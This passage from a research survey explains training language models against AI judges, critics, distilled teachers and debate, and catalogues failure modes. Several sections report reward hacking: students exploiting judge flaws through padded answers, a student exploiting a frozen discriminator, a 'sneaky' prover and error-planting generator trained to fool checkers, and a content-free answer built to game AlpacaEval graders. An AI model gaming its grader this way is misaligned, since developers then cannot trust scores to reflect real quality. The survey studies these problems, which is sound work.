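A judge can also become stronger through training. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a 4B model given only a grading prompt agreed with the reference judge 60.0% of the time, while one trained with GRPO agreed 83.2% of the time. Training the model to imitate a 32B model's written reasoning raised agreement only to 64.7%. When the judges gave only a verdict, training them also improved their students. The trained judge's student peaked at an Elo rating of 961, compared with 476 for the untrained judge's student. With thinking judges, the trained judge's student peaked at 803 but then fell to 501, when the untrained judge's student was at 542.

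Many trained judges depend on a stronger one. *FairJudge* (2026) trains its judge partly with DPO, preferring a stronger judge's verdict over the current judge's. As in SPIN, the quality of the target limits the trained model, and here the target is the stronger judge's verdict. Other methods need only a record of which verdict is correct. J1 (2025), as Raychev and colleagues describe it, uses GRPO and encourages verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 result that open-weight models trained as evaluators can match or exceed GPT-4 on benchmarks for judges.

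*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to testing judges in use. Several versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge each ran knockout tournaments among eight answers to a prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference answers. The winners picked by the judge trained with the new method did 7.6 percentage points better than those picked by a GRPO-trained judge. According to the paper, training a separate student with each judge would be the strongest test but would take too many full runs. Given Raychev and colleagues' results, the judge that picks better answers might not train a better student.

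The developers of the most capable models have no stronger judge, so they cannot use the approach in *FairJudge*. They can still use the student's own samples if their judge is more accurate than chance on the student's current answers. In the studies above, this accuracy came mostly from human feedback. Human rankings produced most of the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' judge, and Reddit votes trained the reference judge from which all of Raychev and colleagues' smaller judges learned. Yuan and colleagues hope that self-judging will eventually improve models beyond the level of human feedback. Their evidence that a judge can improve by itself is the three-point rise in accuracy over two rounds.

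## Critics that say more than which answer is better

A preference label has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. If one answer had a 90% chance of winning, the label conveys about 0.47 bits on average. The answers may be hundreds of tokens long, and the label doesn't show which tokens made the difference. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, makes the same point about reinforcement learning with one reward per answer. A student model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mixed up the order of operations or made a calculation error.

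Judges often produce more information than the student receives. DNO's judge awards up to six points per answer, but DNO uses the points only to choose which answers to pair. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges write out their reasoning, but the student receives only the verdict. The methods below pass more of the judge's information on to the student.

| Signal | What the critic reads | What it returns | How it enters the update |
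|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Two answers | One choice | DPO on the pair |
| Written critique | One answer | A description of its faults | A revised answer joins the training data |
| Rubric score | One answer and a list of criteria | A mark for each criterion | The total is the reward |
| Step verdict | A partial solution and its latest step | Right or wrong, with a reason | A correct verdict earns the critic a reward |
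| Token probabilities | One answer | A probability for every token | Each token gets its own reward |
| Judged contest | Arguments for two sides | A confidence in each side | The confidence softens the DPO label |

### Written critiques

The simplest way to train on a critique is to turn it into a preference pair.

1. *Answer.* The student answers a prompt.
2. *Criticise.* The critic writes down what is wrong with the answer.
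3. *Revise.* The student or the critic rewrites the answer to fix those faults.
4. *Update.* The student trains with DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

The critique itself is not used after step 3, but its effect remains in the difference between two otherwise similar answers. This makes the faults easier to identify than they would be from two independent samples. The loop labels the revision as preferred, but a mistaken critique can make a good answer worse. Developers can have a judge compare the two versions before training to catch such cases. When a stronger critic writes the revision, it is also a teacher answer, though one that stays close to what the student wrote.

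Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a supervised fine-tuning version of this loop before its reinforcement learning stage. The model criticised its own answers against written principles, revised them, and was then trained to imitate the revisions. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to make small corrections to answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training Llama on 32,000 pairs of original and corrected answers, with a variant of DPO, closed 45% of its gap with GPT-4 Turbo on the MixEval-Hard benchmark.

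*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of self-play with a critic. One model played a buyer and another a seller, while a third read the negotiation and gave one of them advice. That player then negotiated again with the earlier dialogue and the advice in its prompt. Stronger models got better prices over several rounds but ran a higher risk of ending without a deal, and some weaker models could not use the advice. The players' parameters never changed, so any improvement depended on keeping the earlier dialogue and advice in the prompt.

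Reinforcement learning can make such improvements permanent, and critiques help most where ordinary rewards give no signal. If a student model fails a maths problem on every attempt, all its answers earn the same reward, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has the student revise its failed answers using a critique, then trains on the originals and revisions together. A single correct revision is enough to make the rewards differ. Critiques can also guide open-ended work that no program can check, as in the Claude Haiku 4.5 experiment described earlier.

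### Rubric scores as rewards

Unlike a conventional reward model, a *generative reward model* writes an evaluation first and then derives the score from it. A rubric splits that evaluation into separate criteria. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the answer earns a mark $c_i$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 0.7. If the student's other three answers earn 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4, and GRPO weights its updates on the four answers in proportion to +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The rubric scores show how much better the first answer is than the second, while a preference label would only show that it is better. The student still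 receives one number for the whole answer, not the marks for each criterion.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared prompt-specific rubrics with a judge that gave one overall mark. Rubrics raised scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by up to about 30% in relative terms, though this may be partly because HealthBench also grades with rubrics.

Large developers have adopted the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model family, describes replacing conventional reward models with a rubric-guided generative one for tasks that a program cannot check. The student also acts as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with few human annotations, but its account of the method does not compare it with the reward models it replaced. The method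 resembles Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, and carries the same risk that one misconception will affect both the answers and their scores.

### Planting errors to train a critic

Marking individual steps would show the student where a solution went wrong, but labelling steps is slow and requires expertise. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind SPIN) generates the labels with a game. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the *sneaky generator*, plants errors in correct solutions to maths problems. Another copy, the critic, tries to find them.

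1. *Pick a step.* Various other models, the *solvers*, write solutions, and the game selects a correct step at random.
2. *Plant an error.* The sneaky generator chooses one of five error types and rewrites the step.
3. *Check the damage.* The solver completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered version never does.
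4. *Criticise.* The critic reads the solution up to that point, writes a short analysis and gives a verdict on the step.
5. *Reward.* If the critic finds the error, it gets +1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

Both models then train with reinforcement learning on the recorded games. The critic also judges unaltered steps, since it could otherwise win by calling every step wrong. Step 3 supplies the ground truth without a judge. Without the penalty for harmless alterations, the share of the generator's alterations that derailed the solver fell from 21.5% before game training to 12.1% after it.

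The table shows accuracy on three sets of human-labelled steps, half of them correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompt only | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompt only | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| SPC after SFT | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after one round of the game | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
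| SPC after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

The SFT stage depended on manual step labels, although the paper presents the game as removing the need for them. It used human labels from PRM800K, GPT-4's explanations of planted errors, and critiques that a reasoning model drafted and GPT-4 shortened. This stage accounts for more than half of the total gain on each benchmark, including 18.2 of the 23 points on PRM800K. On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, the game made the critic more accepting. Its accuracy on correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, but the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

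The game works only if the generator and critic are evenly matched. After one round, the generator fooled the new critic 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. For the second round, Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead used games between the new generator and the original critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time.

The finished critic was used to guide solvers as they worked, not to train them. When the critic rejected a step, the solver rewrote it, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 78.0% to 83.0%. Combined with a majority vote over five solutions, the method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American school students, from 16.7% to 23.3%, a gain of two correct answers out of 30 problems.

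### A grade for every token

On-policy distillation gives the densest feedback. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the text before it. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rated more likely than the student did, and lowers it for tokens that the teacher rated less likely.

The objective is to minimise the KL divergence from the student $\pi_\theta$ to the teacher $\pi_T$. Because a model writes one token at a time, the divergence over whole answers splits exactly into a sum over tokens:

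$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written before token $t$. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, so called because the average is over the student's answers and not the teacher's. The RLHF objective contains the same term, with the reference policy where the teacher now stands. On-policy distillation drops the reward and keeps the penalty, and Thinking Machines note that developers can implement it by changing one line of existing code.

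Most implementations look only at the token that the student actually wrote, as *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) observes. The token's reward is

$$A_t=\log\frac{p_T}{p_\theta},$$

where $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token at that point. The average of $A_t$ over the student's possible next tokens is minus the KL divergence at that position. In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 6 + 5 × 3?" and the student writes "First 6 + 5 = 11, then 11 × 3 = 33."

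| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 11 (the sum) | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

The large penalty falls on "6", where the student started with the addition. The final answer, 33, is wrong but isn't penalized, because it follows correctly from the earlier mistake. Thinking Machines show the same pattern in a real case. A small Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, and the teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, not the final answer.

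The best a student can do under this objective is match the teacher exactly, so on-policy distillation is a form of imitation, like SFT on teacher answers. SFT trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so a student that makes an early mistake soon reaches contexts missing from that text. On-policy distillation corrects the student in the contexts it reaches. It also lets the student give a narrower range of answers than the teacher. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL penalises answers the teacher would not give, but not the omission of some that it would. However, a student that never writes a useful token cannot be rewarded for it, so developers usually run SFT on teacher answers first.

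### Costs and results

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes these two phases for the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The teacher is either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The results below, which Thinking Machines reproduce from that report, compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

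| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. Nobody ran the longer SFT needed for a direct comparison, but extrapolating the SFT curve suggests that SFT alone would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. That would take 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation, depending on whether the teacher's answers already exist.

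In another experiment, they trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model, which caught up in fewer than ten steps. The copy learned quickly because the first model had already found a good strategy. Distillation passes that strategy on with little compute, but the savings don't include the compute needed to find it.

The teacher adds little compute because it only processes the student's answers and doesn't generate its own. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds on two GPUs, most of it spent sampling the student's answers. A variant that used three fixed models took only 20% longer.

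The teacher can be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%. SPIN, by contrast, uses the earlier model as an opponent and trains the student to move away from it.

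*DeepSeek-V4* reports the largest application. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for fields such as maths and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one student. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model. DeepSeek compares the student's and specialists' full distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because it found that the one-token version gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

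### When a stronger teacher teaches nothing

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher's benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's answers. One teacher was the student model after further reinforcement learning. The other was the 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to the first teacher but learned nothing from the second.

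In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues used the 1.5B model that had been through reinforcement learning as the student. With its own earlier version as the teacher, the student lost all its gains. With the 7B teacher, which scored higher than the student, it fell back to the same level along nearly the same path. The two teachers differed in size and score, but they evidently favoured much the same tokens on the student's answers.

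Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason in a similar way to the student and must have learned something that the student's training did not contain. The 7B model failed as a teacher because it came from the same training recipe as the student, so it did not meet the second condition. Training the student on the teacher's answers before distillation can partly meet the first. When they ran SFT on 200,000 of these answers, a student that had struggled with a differently trained teacher ended up clearly better.

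Both teachers, including the one in the failed run, gave higher average rewards to correct answers than to incorrect ones, and the 7B model separated the two kinds marginally better. Li and colleagues suspect that the 7B model's rewards for individual tokens pulled in conflicting directions and cancelled out, but they have not tested this. Using the same model to rank whole answers might therefore have helped the student when grading each token did not.

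Grading every token also becomes less reliable as answers get longer, because the teacher has to continue text it would not have written. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's reasoning, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the lead was 2 points. Training worked best with answers capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Runs with caps of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training, and the instability started with the tokens at the end of the answers.

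Li and colleagues found that the one-token version worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens at each position, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's finding. But they used one small student and one closely related teacher, and noise may matter more when a student has ten teachers.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports another case of instability. On a set of logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation improved a 0.6-billion-parameter student at first, then collapsed midway through training and never reached the teacher's level. The paper's own variant surpassed the 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5%. On AIME 2024, the variant raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25%.

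### A teacher that supplies only text

Grading tokens requires the teacher's probabilities, and the student and teacher normally have to share a vocabulary. But companies that sell access to their best models often return only text. For this case, *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) requires that the feedback come from the teacher's text and that it assess what the current student writes. SFT on teacher answers meets only the first requirement.

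Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a *discriminator* to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Its score for an answer is the student's reward in GRPO, and the discriminator keeps training as the student changes. SPIN is based on the same game, but its scoring function is built from the student's own probabilities rather than being a separate network. The discriminator rewards answers that resemble the teacher's, which are not necessarily better answers.

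*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the best possible discriminator gives an answer the score

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the non-teacher answers it trains on and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. If those answers come from the current student, the logarithm equals the sum of the token rewards $A_t$. The discriminator can therefore recover the total from text alone, but not how the total divides among the tokens.

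Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher in their experiments. GPT-4o graded the students against reference answers it had written itself, and gave the teacher 51.7 on 500 held-out chatbot prompts.

| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's answers | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
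| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Training with the discriminator beat SFT for every student, and human raters mostly agreed. The claim that the 14B student matches GPT-5-Chat is weaker than it sounds, because the same measure put the untrained student only 1.7 points behind. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which checkpoint to report. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher yet scored lower, which suggests it learned phrasing more than substance. Updating the discriminator was essential because the student began to exploit a frozen one after about 300 steps.

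A critic can also score answers against a rubric. *TAD* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a method called ROPD that compares the teacher's answers with the student's, derives a rubric for each prompt from the differences, and scores the student's new answers against it. A developer can read these rubrics, unlike a discriminator's score.

### Contests before a judge

All the token-level methods need a teacher worth copying. Debate is instead designed for cases where the judge has less knowledge than the models it judges. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and the judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed.

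In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. At each of its turns, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side.

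Ordinary DPO would keep only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues instead turn the two rewards into a target probability,

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,r(y_0)-\gamma\,r(y_1)\big),\qquad \gamma=7,$$

and fit the DPO probability to it with a cross-entropy loss, plus a small SFT term for the better speech. If two speeches lead to confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, the target is 0.80. For 0.62 and 0.60 it is about 0.53, so the student barely changes. Versions of this loss that used the logarithm or the log-odds of the confidence won 67% and 71% of debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, and using the confidence directly did better still.

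After two iterations, the debater won 67% of debates against other checkpoints, up from 31% after SFT. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points over 433 questions, although the debaters' rewards did not depend on which answer was correct. As a control, Arnesen and colleagues trained a *consultant*, which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. It learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

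Seeing the evidence for both answers seems to help the judge more than rebuttal does, so debate may not work for the reason its inventors gave. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% with two consultants' speeches shown side by side, each written without seeing the other. One-round debates, in which neither side can reply, worked as well as two-round ones. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the SFT model did, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself.

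The judge here was the more capable model and lacked only the text, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge with weaker reasoning could supervise a stronger debater. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school maths problems were correct, and rewarded a larger model, the prover, for solutions the verifier accepted. Those solutions had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check, including for people working under time pressure.

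Unlike the debaters, the provers need known correct answers, because their rewards depend on whether each solution is right. The aim also differs from that of most methods here, since a weak verifier cannot teach the prover to solve harder problems. It can only favour solutions it can follow, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that this reduced the prover's performance.

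## How training against a judge goes wrong

A judge that picks the better answer more often than not will improve the student at first. But training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including bad answers it rewards by mistake. These mistakes matter more over repeated rounds, because the student soon stops writing the answers that the judge correctly marks down.

Suppose a student can give a terse, full or padded answer to a prompt, with true qualities of 7, 8 and 5 out of 10. The judge scores the terse and full answers correctly but gives the padded one 8.3. With $\beta=1$ and the reference reset every round, an exact update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\text{score}}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

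| Round | Terse | Full | Padded | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 8.03 | 7.59 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 8.12 | 6.77 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 8.28 | 5.20 |

For three rounds, the student mostly replaces terse answers with full ones, which the judge correctly prefers. After that, almost no terse answers remain, and the only choice left is between answers that the judge assesses wrongly. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would keep training. A fixed reference would have kept the student at round 1, with a true quality of 7.47, losing some of the improvement but avoiding the later decline in quality.

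### Over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the regime in which raising the reward being optimised lowers the true reward. Measuring it requires a second score that researchers trust more than the judge's, and collecting enough human labels for this is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people. It trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then tracked the gold score while optimising against a proxy. Over-optimisation occurred both with reinforcement learning and when the proxy picked the best of many samples.

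For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where its derivative is zero, and falls back to its starting value at $d=e^{a/b}$. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, the whole gain is lost once the divergence reaches $e^2\approx7.4$ times its value at the peak, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Both constants vary smoothly with the size of the proxy and less smoothly with the amount of data it was trained on.

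DPO has no separate reward model, but it shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the trusted score and found that the formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well as the formula, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation.

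It is less clear whether fresh samples delay the decline. Guo and colleagues' online student kept improving after the offline one had begun to decline, but its labels also came from a different source, so fresh samples may not explain the difference. Fresh samples clearly aren't enough to prevent exploitation when the judge has a flaw the student can reach. Ye and colleagues' student sampled new answers throughout and still learned to exploit a frozen discriminator.

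A better judge seems to raise a student's peak performance but not prevent the later decline. Raychev and colleagues got better students with larger judges, but when they used a thinking judge trained for accuracy, the student still fell far below its peak. None of these studies measured how much further a stronger judge lets a student move from its starting point before the decline begins.

### Longer answers

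The most visible symptom is that responses get longer. The table gives average lengths before training and after each iteration. The DNO figures from Rosset and colleagues are in words, measured on training prompts, and those from Tsai and colleagues are in characters, measured on AlpacaEval.

| Run | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, 2024 (words) | 162 | 671 | 361 | – |
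| DNO, only teacher wins allowed (words) | 162 | 359 | 256 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 study (characters) | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, 2026 study (characters) | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

Rosset and colleagues consider the spike after the first round wasted computation on a spurious signal, and say they lacked a good way to control it. In the later study, a small share of very long answers raised Llama's average length. The median answer was 2,796 characters long, but about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit.

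Mistral's figure of 7,506 may include repetition as well as elaboration. After two iterations, the same model wrote 2,951 characters on average when sampled for training but 5,365 on AlpacaEval. Both the prompts and the sampling settings differed. On AlpacaEval the model nearly always took the most likely next token, which can make a model repeat itself. Tsai and colleagues didn't count how many of Mistral's answers reached the limit.

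At least three things push length up:

- **The judge.** Graders like long answers, and five of the six points in DNO's rubric carry no penalty for length.
- **The loss.** An implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If a student's training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 400-token answer gains 4. When the longer answer is the preferred one, the loss falls even if the student has learned nothing about its content.
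- **Limited capacity.** The 2024 scaling study found that small students, and students that stay close to their reference, rely more on simple features such as length. This would fit a spike in the first round, before the student has moved far.

It is unclear whether the teacher's answers limit how long the model's answers become. In the run that accepted only teacher wins, answers had grown by 197 words at their peak, compared with 509 for the full method, which suggests that they do. But when Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's answers altogether, the final answers were also shorter, averaging 2,648 characters compared with 5,324 for the full method. The full method's average differed by about 1,500 characters between two runs, so neither comparison is conclusive.

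Developers can correct for length during training or afterwards. In the 2024 scaling study, adding a length correction to the DPO loss changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A student that can no longer gain by writing more may exploit some other weakness in the judge.

The length-controlled win rate adjusts only the score and does not change training, so it cannot show whether the extra text helped the reader. Its length term also levels off, so the regression treats an extremely long answer much like a long one. Tsai and colleagues point out that longer answers alone do not prove that a student is exploiting its judge, though exploitation would also make answers longer. They suggest comparing answers of matched length but have not done so.

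### When the teacher also grades

Language models tend to prefer their own answers, and researchers disagree about how much of this *self-preference* is a fault. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that early tests didn't separate bias from real differences in quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified self-preference from bias by using questions with known answers, including the maths set MATH500 and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly when those answers were correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer them. In a loop where the teacher also judges, its preference for its own answers would usually be justified,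 but it would also label some of its mistakes as preferred, and the student would train on them.

The judge's scores in DNO are not enough to distinguish these cases. Tsai and colleagues also always placed GPT-4o's own answer last of the six, so any bias the judge has for or against the last position always affects the teacher's answer.

*Preference leakage* is a form of this problem that affects benchmarks. A student model picks up its teacher's habits, and a grader related to the teacher rewards them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured the effect using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and graders. (This is not the Li group whose distillation experiments appear in the previous section.) Each teacher answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and each set of answers was used to train a separate copy of one base model by SFT. The three teachers then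 graded the students against one another.

For a pair of teachers, the leakage score asks how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If $w$ is the win rate that each teacher gives its own student and the students are otherwise evenly matched, the score is

$$\frac{w-0.5}{0.5}=2w-1.$$

A score of 24% therefore means that each teacher prefers its own student in about 62% of comparisons.

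| Relation between teacher and grader | Leakage score | Equivalent win rate for own student |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Grader's own student is the teacher | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

These figures come from Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the paired graders. When GPT-4o was paired with Llama, leakage was only −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Both pairings with high scores include Gemini, so the leakage score may reflect how much the two graders' preferences differ as well as how strongly each grader favours its own student.

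Most of the leakage came from imitation. When the students first trained on human-written answers and then used DPO on pairs of their own samples, with the teacher supplying only the labels, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. DNO uses both imitation and teacher labels, and GPT-4o also graded the benchmark in Tsai and colleagues' study. Some of the gain probably comes from resembling GPT-4o, but we can't use a leakage score from a different set-up to work out how many points to subtract.

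The graders do not seem to recognise their students' answers, since they did no better than chance when asked directly. A small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82% accuracy. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher for writing and programming.

Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng et al. (2025), who reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a program that gave the same answer to every instruction. Even with length control, this answer, which had no content, scored far above anything that the loops in this literature have produced against GPT-4 Turbo. Zheng et al. designed it to fool the grader, so the result does not show that ordinary training finds anything similar. A student can only be rewarded for answers it samples, and it would be unlikely to sample this one.

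### Lost skills

A student can also get worse at things the judge doesn't test. Rosset and colleagues ran the Open LLM Leaderboard tests on their students.

| Student | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC (science) | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.5 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 66.8 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
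| DNO, iteration 3 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 67.5 |
| SPIN rule, iteration 3 | 44.8 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 62.3 | 66.0 |

The average score rises while arithmetic gets steadily worse. Rosset and colleagues expected no regression on reasoning tests, and in their discussion they stress the gains on ARC and do not mention GSM8K. Two thirds of DNO's drop in arithmetic came in the first iteration, when its answers also became much longer. Length cannot fully explain the drop, because the SPIN student wrote shorter answers than the DNO student and its score fell twice as much.

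The drop in accuracy after SPIN seems odd because Chen and colleagues' original run raised GSM8K accuracy from 27% to 39%. Their student model started much lower and had more to learn from the target answers. The student that started at 63.5% could already solve most of the problems, and training it towards chatbot answers may have disrupted how it set out its working. Nobody has checked whether it lost accuracy because it made arithmetic errors or because the marking program couldn't parse its answers.

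Rosset and colleagues' larger run shows a similar split. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 7.42 after two iterations, then fell to 6.75 after five, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval more than doubled between the second and fifth iterations. MT-Bench is small and noisy, but we would expect over-optimisation to produce this pattern, with one benchmark still rising while another falls.

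### Lost variety and stalled progress

Every exact update concentrates probability on the answers the judge scores highest, so some loss of variety is unavoidable. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the judge was the student's own starting model and an answer's reward was the probability that this model gave it. The part of the reward common to all the paper's judges correlated with the student's own probabilities at $r=0.98$ or higher, so training pushed the student towards its most typical output, and variety collapsed.

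Training on written verdicts can also make a student's outputs repetitive. Raychev and colleagues' student began nearly every story with the same line. Quality scores do not detect this repetition, because the judge compares each story only with another model's story.

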